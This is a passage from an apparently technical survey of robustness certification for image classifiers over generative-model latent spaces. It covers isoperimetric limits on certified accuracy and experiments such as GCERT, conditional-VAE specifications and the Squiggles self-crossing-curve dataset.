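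In another test, the researchers joined the code of a photograph to the code of its mirror image with a segment, along which the decoded images showed a head turning from one side to the other. The detector's output was provably constant for 32 of the 40 attributes. When they moved a code along a segment in the direction that adds a mustache, the output was provably constant for 30 attributes. For the attribute "no beard", it stayed the same on about 83.5% of the segment.

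These tests use the detector's answer at the first end of the segment as the required answer, so a detector that is wrong about every image on the segment gets a perfect score. It is also unclear whether a change of answer is an error. If some of the pictures with an added mustache also show a beard, the detector should change its answer on "no beard".

The argument for a constant label as the head turns is that none of the 40 attributes describes pose. That is reasonable for the photograph and its mirror image, but it doesn't establish what the decoder generates between them. Yuan and colleagues object that the person's apparent gender, which is one of CelebA's attributes, may also change along a path between two orientations of a face. If it did, a certificate for that attribute would require a wrong answer partway along the path.

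*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* acknowledges that its method needs a trusted generator to test the detector, or vice versa. If neither is trusted, the proof shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other. Trusting the generator means assuming that the true attribute stays constant along the segment, which is the assumption in question.

### One direction, one property

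Yuan and colleagues try to make the generator more trustworthy. They want each direction in latent space to change one property of the picture, which they call independence, and to change it gradually, which they call continuity.

The method finds the directions by computing the Jacobian J of the generator at a code z. This matrix describes how each pixel responds to a tiny change in each number of the code. The method separates JᵀJ into a low-rank part and noise, then decomposes the low-rank part into perpendicular directions. Each direction that noticeably changes the picture serves as a separate type of change. There were about 35 such directions for large face photographs but only two to four for CIFAR-10.

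For continuity, they add a penalty during training that keeps the image at an intermediate code close to the image at whichever end is nearer. The aim is to satisfy

(1/C) · dist(z, z′) ≤ dist(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C · dist(z, z′)

for some constant C, where the distance between images stands for a difference in meaning. The right-hand inequality rules out sudden jumps. The left-hand inequality requires the picture to keep changing as the code moves. Neither prevents the change from crossing into another class, because a 7 can turn into a 1 perfectly smoothly.

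Independence helps more, since a direction that only rotates a digit cannot also remove its bar. But the Jacobian describes the generator only near one code, and the certified segment can extend well beyond that neighborhood. Yuan and colleagues tested their generators by measuring the smallest rectangle around each digit. In 10,000 continuity checks per setting, the change at an intermediate code never exceeded the change between the ends. They also found that, for example, shifting a digit did not rotate it. These tests support the claim that the generator makes the intended geometric change, but they don't check whether the digit keeps its class.

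GCERT's certificates are described as sound and complete. Here, a segment is sound if it contains every intended altered image, and complete if it contains no others. Both properties describe how well the segment matches the chosen change, so a segment can have both and still contain images with different true labels.

On 100 MNIST test images, the method measured how much rotation, shifting and resizing each of four classifiers could provably tolerate without changing its answer. A small fully connected network tolerated an average rotation of 41.1°, a shift of 6.5 pixels and a 32% change in size. The best network, a deeper one trained on geometrically altered digits, reached 90.0°, 9.3 pixels and 51%. Certification took less than four seconds per image.

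A tolerance of 90° is not obviously desirable. If a 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, turning the 6 a quarter-turn clockwise gives the same picture as turning the 9 a quarter-turn anticlockwise, so this picture has no single correct label. Yet more tolerance improves the score at every angle.

The face recognition test has a similar difficulty. The network decides whether two photographs show the same person, and the verifier alters one of them. On average over 100 pairs, the network provably kept its answer on at least 60.3% of the segment when the eyes changed, which included closing them or adding glasses, and on at least 90.3% when the nose changed size. Closing someone's eyes does not change who they are, but a large enough change to the nose might make the picture look like someone else. Interpreting the nose result therefore requires a limit on how far the nose can change before people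 stop recognising the person.

### Balls around a code

A ball allows all the properties of an image to change at once. *Verification of Neural Networks* uses a separate generator G_c for every class c and calls a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, for each class,

P( f(G_c(z′)) = c for all z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where z is a random code. The definition covers the images that the generator can draw and not only those in a test set. The required label is the generator's class, even for a code that produces a bad picture.

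The evidence for that label comes from five people who looked at 100 generated digits. They identified 96 correctly, and the other four were "rubbish" or misidentified. So for about 4% of random codes, even the picture at the centre of the ball may not show the required class. A classifier that agreed with people on every recognisable image could fail the test on those codes, and on any other code whose ball contained one of them. The people judged separate random images, so their answers don't show how labels vary within a ball.

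Eight classifiers assigned the generator's class to 97.8% to 99.6% of images from generators trained on the standard MNIST data, which is more often than people did. People judged only 100 images, so this difference could be due to chance. It could also arise if classifiers and generators trained on the same data shared some of their mistakes. The study found similar scores for two generators trained on separate sets of digits. This suggests that random variation between generators has little effect on the scores, but it doesn't rule out errors that both generators make.

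The study gives no certified rate for its definition. Each robustness check on a medium-sized network took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, and a good estimate of the rate needs tens of thousands of checks. At one minute each, 10,000 checks would take about a week for one classifier. The study instead searched for two codes within ε of each other whose images the classifier labelled differently, and found such pairs in under a minute. It calls the results realistic adversarial examples, but the definition does not require the two images to have the same true label, so a search that starts from an 8 and ends at a picture of a 3 would count as a success.

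Buzhinsky and colleagues choose the ball more carefully. They start from a way of adding noise to a code that keeps it typical of the generator's input. If z and u are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

z′ = (z + εu) / √(1 + ε²)

also has a standard normal distribution. Without the denominator, the noisy codes would be too long on average. For a given z, this noise is centred on the shrunken code z/√(1 + ε²), and shorter moves from that centre are more likely than longer ones. A limit on how unlikely a move may be is therefore a limit on its length, which gives a ball around the shrunken code. They measure the radius ρ as the length of the move divided by √n, where n is the number of entries in the code. For their 64-number MNIST codes, ρ = 0.3 means a length of 2.4, compared with about 8 for a typical code.

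Shrinking the code moved images towards an average example of their class, which probably also moved them away from other classes. This is a sensible precaution, but the study did not measure its effect on the true label.

At ε = 1, where codes shrink by 29%, the attack failed to change the answer on 41% to 50% of MNIST images at ρ = 0.3, depending on the classifier. At ρ = 0.1, it failed on 16% to 26% of CelebA images, where the task was to predict gender, and on 24% to 40% of bedroom and church images from the LSUN dataset. These percentages are upper limits on what a verifier could certify, because it could not certify the images where the attack succeeded and the attack may have missed errors on others. Buzhinsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates robustness and leave formal verification for later.

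The figures could also overstate how often the classifiers make real mistakes, because a successful attack may have produced an image of another class or no recognisable image at all. On MNIST, the smallest successful moves were so large that they reached parts of the latent space where the generator had not been trained. On CelebA at ε = 0.5, about half of the smallest moves found produced images with visible flaws.

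### A ball of changes to one image

The generator in Wu and colleagues receives a particular image x along with the latent code, and its job is to produce altered versions of that image. It is the decoder of a conditional VAE. The certified set is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where μ(x) and σ(x) are a centre and a scale that other networks calculate for x. Because of this scaling, δ = 0.1 can allow more change for one image than for another, and the value can't be read as a number of degrees or a density of fog.

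The required answer is the dataset's label for x. This label should remain correct because the generator learns from pairs of original and altered images, and the alterations are meant to keep the class. For example, a brighter photograph of a horse still shows a horse. This argument is stronger than the one for a general digit generator, which has also learned the different ways of writing each digit.

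But S(x) contains the images the generator produces, which may differ from the real alterations in its training data. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that S(x) approximates the real alterations well under favourable conditions. As they state it, for each real altered image there is, with high probability, a code of limited length that produces a close match. This guards against S(x) being too small. For the true label to stay constant, S(x) must also exclude images of other classes, and a set that contains every real alteration can still include them.

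Image generators often end with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The verifier can't represent this curve exactly when it analyzes the composed network, so it encloses the curve between two straight lines. If it finds an apparent counterexample between the lines, it checks whether that counterexample lies on the real curve. If not, it adds a bent line that excludes the false counterexample and tries again. For one pair of networks, this refinement raised the average certified δ from 0.273 to 0.287 on CIFAR-10 images with added fog. The approximation can only cause the verifier to miss a valid certificate, but a wrong label in the specification can lead it to certify a wrong answer.

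The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified test images the verifier certified within 20 minutes each.

| Dataset and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, size | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The steep fall for shear could mean that the classifier makes mistakes, that the verifier runs out of time, or that the images stop looking like the original digit, and the counts do not show which. In a separate test, training on images from the learned generator raised the certified share for shear at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%. If the set includes other digits, though, such training also teaches the classifier to ignore the difference between them and the original digit.

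Alexander Robey concedes in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that a specification is only as good as its generative model. The point comes from this work by Wu and colleagues, which Robey co-wrote and included as a chapter. They suggest that when verification fails, people can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This is useful, but it doesn't cover the most worrying case, in which a classifier ignores a real change of class and passes verification. There is then no counterexample, so nobody sees the images. Human checks of the generator's learned changes could catch this problem, but the researchers leave them for future work.

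### When the answer is an action

A network that drives a car must output an action, such as a steering angle. Whether the correct action stays the same depends on the road in the picture, which is sometimes easier to judge than the class of a messy digit. Yuan and colleagues certified a steering network under simulated rain and fog. They left out rotations, shifts and changes to the content of the scene because these could change the correct steering angle. This meets the requirement that the region be chosen by considering its effect on the right answer. Of 500 images, the verifier certified 97.5% under light rain and 70.9% under heavy rain, and 96.2% under light fog and 61.7% under heavy fog.

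Parameshwaran and Wang instead build each region from images with similar actions. They train a VAE on front-camera images from a driving simulator, encoding each image as eight numbers. For a range of actions A, such as steering values from 0.02 to 0.20, they collect the codes of images associated with those actions. They then take the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing these codes, and can enlarge it slightly to include borderline cases. The verifier computes the smallest and largest output of the joined decoder and controller over this shape and checks that both lie in A.

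According to a lemma, every code in the hull decodes to an image whose action belongs to A. The argument is that each code in the hull is a weighted average of collected codes, whose actions all lie in A, so the action for the average must lie in A too. This does not follow, because the decoder and the relation between a road and the correct steering can both be nonlinear. A code halfway between those for a gentle bend and a junction might decode to a road that requires a different action, or to no clear road at all.

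If the action in the lemma is the controller's own output, the lemma already states what the verifier is supposed to check. If it is the correct action, someone has to look at the decoded images or compare them with the simulator, and the proof includes neither step.

The same ambiguity affects how the regions are made. Parameshwaran and Wang describe actions recorded in the simulator, but their formula selects the images for which the controller's own output lies in A. If a controller wrongly steers left at some right-hand bends, the formula puts those images in the left-turn group, and the certificate then requires the controller to keep steering left there.

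## How close typical latent codes lie to another class

Choosing a safe radius requires knowing roughly how far codes usually are from the true boundary. The exact distances depend on the generator and on how people label its images, but a theorem about the normal distribution puts an upper limit on them for most codes, wherever the boundary is.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Of all flat shapes with a given area, a circle has the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and, separately, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s, is the equivalent result for a standard normal distribution. Of all sets with a given probability of containing a randomly drawn point, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface, has the smallest boundary.

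Take any set A of codes, and let A_r contain A together with every code within distance r of it. If A has probability Φ(a), then

P(A_r) ≥ Φ(a + r).

For example, a set that holds half the probability has a = 0. Widening it by 1 raises its probability to at least Φ(1) ≈ 84%, and widening it by 2 to at least Φ(2) ≈ 98%. A half-space grows by exactly this much, and no set with the same starting probability grows by less. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions.

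Distance here means straight-line distance. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proved the same inequality for distance measured as the largest change to any single entry of the code, so it also covers box-shaped regions. A box can reach much further than the inequality guarantees. In 100 dimensions, for example, changing every entry by 0.1 is a move of straight-line length 1.

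### From one set to every class

Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi applied the inequality to classifiers in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. Suppose that labels divide the latent space into K classes and that class i has probability p_i. The proof of their Theorem 1 goes as follows:

1. Let A be the set of all codes outside class i. Its probability is 1 − p_i, which we write as Φ(a_i).
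2. Widen A by r. The new set consists of A and the codes of class i that lie within r of another class.
3. By the inequality, the new set has probability at least Φ(a_i + r). The codes of class i that lie near another class therefore have probability at least Φ(a_i + r) − Φ(a_i).
4. Add this up over all classes.

The result is

P(another class lies within r) ≥ Σ_i [Φ(a_i + r) − Φ(a_i)].

The original theorem concerns distances between images, so it also needs a smooth generator, meaning that a short latent move changes the pixels only slightly. A remark after the theorem drops this condition for distances between codes, because the proof uses only the label of each code and nothing else about the image. The generator's output can therefore change abruptly between nearby codes.

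The theorem is stated for an arbitrary classifier, but the proof also works for any other rule that gives each code one label, because such a rule divides the space in the same way. If every generated image has a true label, the bound therefore applies to the true labels too, and so to the distance d(z) that determines whether a certificate can be right.

### A ceiling on certified accuracy

With ten equally likely classes, every a_i is Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.2816, and the bound becomes

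(Φ(1.2816 + r) − 0.9) / 0.1.

So at least 16% of codes lie within 0.1 of another class, 63% within 0.5 and 89% within 1. For comparison, a typical code with 100 entries has a length of about 10.

Even a perfect classifier cannot have a certificate at any of these codes. What remains is the highest certified accuracy it could reach:

| Equally likely classes | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
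| 2 | 92% | 62% | 32% |
| 10 | 84% | 37% | 11% |
| 100 | 76% | 24% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 17% | 2% |

Improving the verifier or the classifier cannot raise these figures. Classes of unequal size raise them a little, but trained generators seem to keep the classes fairly equal. In *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022) found that each digit made up 9.2% to 10.9% of the output of a GAN trained on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, each class made up 8.3% to 11.9%.

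As in the one-dimensional example, a bad classifier can score higher than a perfect one. With ten equal classes, a classifier that always answers "7" has a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius, while a perfect classifier can reach at most 0.5% at r = 2.

### The nearest code and a random one

Comparing a move of 0.5 with the code's length of 10 makes the move look misleadingly small. Each entry of the code has a standard deviation of 1, so if a single direction in latent space decides the class, a move of 0.5 along it is half a standard deviation. The other 99 directions make the code longer without moving the boundary further away.

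To change the class, a move must also go towards the boundary. If two classes are separated by a flat boundary through the middle of a 100-dimensional space, about 68% of codes lie within a distance of 1 from it. But a random move of length 1 typically goes only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary, and it changes the class of only about 3% of codes. The random walk in *Verification of Neural Networks* could therefore show similar pictures from step to step even if most of its codes were close to another class.

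The codes with a different label can also make up a very small part of a ball. If a code lies 0.5 from that flat boundary, less than one ten-millionth of the volume of the ball of radius 1 around it is on the other side. Sampling would almost never find those codes, but a certificate has to cover them.

### How real classes compare with the bound

These percentages are minimums, and the actual shares depend on the shape of the classes. Two classes with a flat boundary match the minimum exactly, as in the earlier example with the sign of z. For ten classes to match it, each would have to be a half-space, but half-spaces that don't overlap have parallel boundaries, so at most two can fit. With ten equal classes, the share of codes within 0.5 of another class is therefore always above 63%.

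The share of codes that lie close to another class can be far above the general lower bound. The Fawzis' paper includes an example in which two classes alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, in cells of side 1. In d dimensions, at least a fraction 1 − (1 − r)^d of codes then lie within r of the other class. With d = 100 and r = 0.01, that is 63%, whereas the minimum guaranteed by the general two-class bound is less than 1%.

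Only the simplest latent spaces of real GANs have close to flat class boundaries, though the rest are still far from a checkerboard. Issenhuth and colleagues trained a linear rule to predict an image's class from its code, which works well if the boundaries are flat. They also drew straight lines between codes of the same class and checked whether the images in between kept that class. A trained classifier supplied all the labels.

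| Training data | Linear rule correct | Lines that stay in the class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65–71% | 75–84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27–31% | 39–42% |

Some of the drop from MNIST to CIFAR-100 may come from the classifier, which got only 61.8% of real CIFAR-100 test images right. Still, the bound seems to be a fair approximation for digits and too optimistic for photographs.

For GANs with 100-entry codes, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* also reports how far codes are from a change in a trained classifier's answer. According to the bound, at least a quarter of codes must lie within 0.16 of a change. For three classifiers of house numbers, a search found a change within about 0.06 for a quarter of codes. For three CIFAR-10 classifiers, the corresponding distance was 0.025 to 0.036, and it was largest for a network with adversarial training. The search may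 have missed shorter moves, so the real distances could be smaller.

Some of these moves may have changed the true label as well, because the experiment recorded only the classifier's answers. Another theorem in the paper suggests that such moves are common. It concerns two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of images, and either of them can be the true labels. If no class is too large, then for at least

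1 − √(π/2) · e^(−r²/2) − 2δ

of codes, a single move of length r or less makes both abandon their original label. For a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, this is 73% of codes at r = 2. So for most codes there is a move of that length that changes the classifier's answer and what people see at once.

### Images with no clear class

The analysis so far assumes that every image has a true label, but real generators also produce in-between images that belong to no class. Tanielian and colleagues used the same isoperimetric inequality to calculate the minimum share of such images in a generator's output.

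This weakens the bound considerably. Suppose that nobody can label the images from 10% of codes and that ten classes share the rest equally. Count only moves that end at a clear image of another class. For each class, the other nine now have a total probability of 81%. When we widen that set by r, it may spread into the unlabelable codes before it reaches the class we started from. The guaranteed share of codes near another class falls to

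10 · [Φ(0.878 + r) − 0.91].

This is 60% instead of 89% at r = 1, 6% instead of 63% at r = 0.5, and 0% at r = 0.1.

However, the unlabelable images hardly change the upper limit on certification, because a classifier must still give them some answer, so its answers divide the whole space into ten parts. If the parts are equal, it can certify at most 37% of codes at r = 0.5. Even if all of these codes give clear images, they make up 42% of the codes that do. So it may be that most codes are far enough from every other class for a correct certificate, but that no single classifier can certify more than a minority of them.

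### A generator that is told the class

A class-conditional generator seems to avoid this problem. If every code for the class "7" produces a 7, the true label is the same across the whole latent space, and a certificate for "7" is correct at any radius. The label can change only where the generator makes a mistake and produces something other than a 7.

The inequality implies that if a share q of the codes for one class produce something else, at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r) of that class's codes are within distance r of one of these mistakes. This second share includes the mistakes themselves.

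| Codes with the wrong class | Within 0.5 of one | Within 1 | Within 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 14% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| 6% | 15% | 29% | 67% |
| 35% | 55% | 73% | 95% |

At a 1% mistake rate, a perfect classifier could have a certificate for the requested class at no more than 91% of codes for r = 1 and 63% for r = 2. These limits are much higher than the 11% and 0.5% for ten classes that share one space, but the guarantee is still far from complete.

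The last two rows roughly match the mismatch rates that *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) reports for class-conditional diffusion models. A separate classifier assigned the requested class to 94.1% of generated images for CIFAR-10 and 65.2% for CIFAR-100. Some of the mismatches must be classifier errors, because a network of the same type was right on only 95.3% and 79.0% of real test images. The true mismatch rate for CIFAR-10 could be much closer to 1%. When Peng and Jin added one wrongly labelled training example for every ten correct ones, the share of CIFAR-10 images assigned the requested class fell to 84.2%, while a standard measure of image quality stayed fairly stable.

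The distribution of mistakes across classes also matters. Suppose that 1% of all codes are mistakes and that they all belong to one class out of ten. A tenth of that class is then wrong, and the other nine classes have no mistakes. The guaranteed share of all codes within 1 of a mistake drops from 9% to 4%, and the share within 2 drops from 37% to 8%. If a generator confused only 7s with 1s, the other eight digits would be safe to certify.

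### Limits for imperfect classifiers

The same calculation works for a classifier's mistakes instead of the generator's. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses it to derive an upper limit on how robust any classifier can be if it makes a given number of ordinary errors. The paper uses the error-region definition of risk, so its limit, unlike the Fawzis', does not apply to a perfect classifier.

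Zhang and colleagues measure distance in pixels. If a latent move of length s changes the generated image by at most L·s, for some constant L, then a move of length ε/L changes it by at most ε. For a classifier with an error rate of α in every class, at least a fraction Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L) of images therefore lie within ε of an error. With α = 5% and ε/L = 1, this fraction is about 26%, so robust accuracy cannot exceed about 74%.

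In practice ε/L was much smaller than 1. The estimates of L were about 8 to 10 for the digits 0 to 4 in a conditional GAN trained on MNIST, and 27 for an unconditional GAN, which has to cross between classes. With the unconditional value, the Fawzis' theorem puts no limit on robustness for ε below 3. The next table compares the limits for conditional GANs with the best accuracy under attack that any of the trained classifiers reached. ImageNet10 is a set of generated photographs in ten classes.

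| Images | ε | Limit | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Generated MNIST | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet10 | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

They conclude that geometry alone doesn't explain why classifiers are so easy to attack. The evidence for this is good, even though the limits are not exact. They estimated L from random nearby codes, which tend to miss the steepest direction, so the real L is probably larger, which would raise the limits and widen the gap. When they restricted attacks to images the generator could produce for the same class, the classifiers did much better and came closer to the limit, especially on ImageNet10.

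Throughout, the requested class served as the true label, so some of the errors they counted may have been the generator's.

Zhang and Evans (2021), two of the same researchers, later objected in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that bounds of this type ignore where errors occur. In a simple two-class model, the errors that meet the bound form a half-space deep inside one class, where images are easiest to classify, but real classifiers make their mistakes on ambiguous images. To measure ambiguity, Zhang and Evans used a dataset in which many people had labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's score is 0 if everyone chose the official label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. The average score was below 0.1 for all test images but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that leading robust classifiers got wrong.

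They then estimated the limit again, allowing only sets of errors with an average score of at least 0.17. For pixel changes of up to 8/255 and an ordinary error rate of at least 8%, the highest possible robust accuracy fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best classifier at the time reached 66%. Letting a classifier skip the most doubtful 2% of images raised robust accuracy only slightly, from 59.5% to 60.4% for one network.

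This work concerns photographs and pixel distance, but the objection also applies to the table of generator mistakes. The figures in that table are lowest when all the mistakes lie together beyond one flat boundary. Mistakes scattered over many small patches would be close to far more codes. The error rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, so people would have to look at images from across the latent space.

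### Are people fooled too?

The theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* applies to every classifier, including human vision. If a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space could produce the real distribution of natural images, then for most images a small pixel change would alter what people see. So if people's judgments are stable under small changes, natural images cannot come from such a generator. The paper notes that the two do not yet conflict at 100 dimensions, where the bounds are still large. It also suggests using a different generator for each class to avoid the conflict.

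Human judgments of image categories are less stable than most people assumed. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs by much less than the usual distance between two natural images. They showed each picture for a fifth of a second and asked people to choose among nine animal categories. Changes guided by an ordinary network barely affected people's answers, but when an adversarially trained network guided them, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. When these changes targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* also reports attacked CIFAR-10 images that people no longer recognised.

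*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a more general theorem, which covers any classifier of n-by-n images. In every class but one, a change whose length grows only like √n is enough to alter the label of almost every image. For large images, this change is small relative to the distance between two random images, which grows like n. But the theorem counts all possible images equally, and nearly all of those are static, so it adds less here than it seems to.

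The findings of Gaziv and colleagues favour the side of the dilemma on which small changes alter what people see. Because the true label is whatever people see, it changes too, so they are not really fooled.

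## Measuring label changes where the true label can be computed

Isoperimetric bounds give only the minimum share of codes that lie near another class. Finding the actual share requires moving codes and checking the true label after each move. A person would have to check every new image of handwriting or every new photograph, but a program can check synthetic images whose class follows from a formula.

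In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built Squiggles, a dataset where the true label can be computed, and used it to measure how far latent codes are from a real change of class.

### Curves that cross themselves

Each Squiggles image shows one curve, and the task is to say whether it crosses itself. In the main version, a latent code has 1,200 numbers, four for each of 300 sine waves. They set the wave's horizontal size a, vertical size b, frequency ω and phase φ. The curve is the sum of the waves,

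Θ(t) = Σ_i (a_i, b_i) · sin(ω_i t + φ_i), for t from −2 to 2.

The phases come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π, and all the other numbers from a standard normal distribution.

The generator computes 100 points along the curve. To make the image, it scales and centres the points, then shades each pixel in a 60 × 60 grid according to its distance from the nearest point. To find the label, a geometry program joins the points with straight segments and checks whether any segments cross. About 35% of the curves cross themselves. Every code has exactly one true label, so every image can be labelled.

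The path from latent code to image to classifier output is differentiable, so a search can use the gradient to find small changes to the code that would push the classifier towards the other answer. The true label has no useful gradient because it jumps from one value to the other, but the program can recompute it after any move.

Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66,355,200 curves, showing it each curve only once. That is about 55 times as many images as in the ImageNet photo dataset. They used so many because they wanted the remaining errors not to be simply the result of too little data. The network classified 98.75% of 98,304 test curves correctly, compared with 97.95% when trained on about 2 million curves and 89.35% when trained on about 33,000.

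### Searching for the true boundary

There is no formula for the distance from a code to the true boundary, so Kindermans and Staats estimated it with a targeted attack. The attack takes 100 small steps towards the other class, following a classifier's gradient, and pulls the code back whenever it leaves a ball of a chosen radius. They ran it at nine radii, doubling from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recomputed the true label each time. The estimated distance is the smallest radius at which the true label changed.

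A second network guided the search, because mistakes by the classifier under study could have misdirected the search. The second network was trained on curves from a different formula, a polynomial with random coefficients, and classified 97.59% of the sine-wave curves correctly. Its errors can make the search miss the boundary or reach it by an indirect route, but they cannot produce a false change of label, because the geometry program checks the result. Each estimate is therefore an upper bound on the true distance.

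About 6% of ordinary curves were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the curves the classifier got wrong. For scale, two random codes are typically about 61 apart. If these shares hold for the whole test set, the classifier was wrong on roughly 11% of the curves within 0.01875 of the boundary and 0.6% of the others.

Some of the errors near the boundary may be unavoidable. The label depends on the 100 points, but the classifier receives only pixels, and a crossing can be too small to show up clearly at 60 × 60 pixels. Many of the misclassified curves have crossings that are hard to spot, which is why Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable. At 120 × 120 pixels, accuracy rose to 99.59%.

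### Latent attacks and pixel attacks

To look for classifier errors, they ran latent attacks at the same nine radii and compared the classifier's prediction with the recomputed label. Accuracy was lowest at radius 0.075, where it was still 94.8%. A pixel attack of norm 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%, although the latent and pixel norms measure different things.

The pixel attack succeeded on almost any curve, no matter how far the curve was from the true boundary. The errors from latent attacks were closer to the boundary than ordinary curves, but not as close as ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats are confident that nearly all the successful pixel attacks left the manifold, because they know exactly which images the generator can draw.

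They tested this explanation by adding random noise to the training images, so that slightly altered images became part of the training data. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly near the true boundary. The defence worked less well at the higher resolution of 120 × 120, where accuracy was 88.52% under an attack with twice the norm, which allows the same change per pixel.

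Accuracy did not fall steadily as the latent attacks grew. Larger moves changed more true labels but often produced curves easier to classify. For example, a curve that almost touches itself can turn into one with a large, obvious loop, and the classifier correctly changes its answer.

A larger ball contains every error in the smaller one, so the share of codes with no error nearby can only fall or stay the same as the ball grows. Accuracy still recovered because the attack is designed to change the classifier's original answer, and crossing the true boundary is an easy way to do that. A search that had to keep the true label might find more errors, so the 94.8% is an upper limit on error-region robustness at that radius.

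### What a certificate would demand of these curves

At a radius of 0.01875, at least 6% of codes, or about 5,900 curves in the test set, have a curve of the other class in their latent ball. The true share could be higher because the search may have missed shorter routes to the boundary. No certificate at this radius can be right throughout the ball for these codes, so a perfect classifier could be certified on at most 94% of codes.

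The 6% is also a lower bound for every larger radius. At a radius of 0.075, it already exceeds the 5.2% error rate from the most damaging latent attack. An evaluation that kept the original labels could therefore give a perfect classifier a lower robustness score than this network's measured accuracy.

Kindermans and Staats also plotted the share of curves that kept their true label after a latent attack, which fell as the radius grew. If a share u keep their label at some radius, a classifier certified at that radius must give a wrong answer somewhere in the ball for at least 1 − u of the curves. The isoperimetric bound, adjusted for the uniformly distributed phases, implies that this happens for at least 18% of curves at radius 0.6, 34% at 1.2, 63% at 2.4 and 93% at 4.8. The real shares are probably much higher, because at radius 0.01875 the same calculation gives a lower bound of only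 0.6%, a tenth of the share the search found.

A better classifier would not change any of these shares. At 120 × 120 pixels, the most effective latent attack reduced accuracy only to 98.62%, so on-manifold errors became much rarer. But the true boundary did not move, because the labels depend on the 100 points, not the resolution.

### Classes that are separate by construction

The 500-dimensional example of Jacobsen and colleagues uses concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, taken from the earlier paper *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). The attack in that earlier paper moves a point in small steps and restores its original distance from the center after each one. The point therefore stays on its own sphere and keeps its true label, so any misclassification the attack finds is a real error.

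A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but the attack still found errors, which occupied so little of the sphere that random testing had missed them. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose correctness they could check exactly. It rotates the input to get z, then compares Σ α_i z_i² with 1, where the 500 coefficients α_i are learned. It classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if each coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients were in this range. With 1 million, the network again made no errors in 20 million tests, but more than half of its coefficients were outside the range.

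These proofs can require the same answer across a whole sphere because the true label never changes there. In Squiggles, the true label can change because both classes share one latent space.

Kindermans and Staats criticise Gilmer et al. and Stutz et al. for assuming that the classes lie on disconnected manifolds. Like Luzi et al., they give the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST as a counterexample. A study that separates the classes removes the true boundary from the latent space, so it cannot measure how far an image is from that boundary or whether an error occurred on a difficult image.

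The criticism applies to the experiments of Stutz and colleagues more than to their definition. The definition allows for a change of class, which they illustrate with a 5 that turns into a 6. But when they use class-specific decoders, they assume that such changes don't happen, and in FONTS, their synthetic set of letters, the class is a setting that the attack does not change. The sphere results are sound because the classes are in fact separated in the data, but they don't show how large a latent ball can be when classes meet.

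The two studies also differ on how common on-manifold errors are. On the spheres, errors lie close to typical points even though the error rate is tiny, while the latent attacks in Squiggles found few errors. The search methods may explain part of this difference. An attack on a sphere can never change the true label, so it continues until it finds a real error, while a latent attack on a curve can cross the true boundary.

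In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) studied rendered objects and simple data drawn from two separate uniform distributions. Even for classifiers with over 99% accuracy, their search found an error near almost every correctly classified point, unless the training set was extremely large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount of data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough. When plotted, the errors lay in a band next to the edge of the class.

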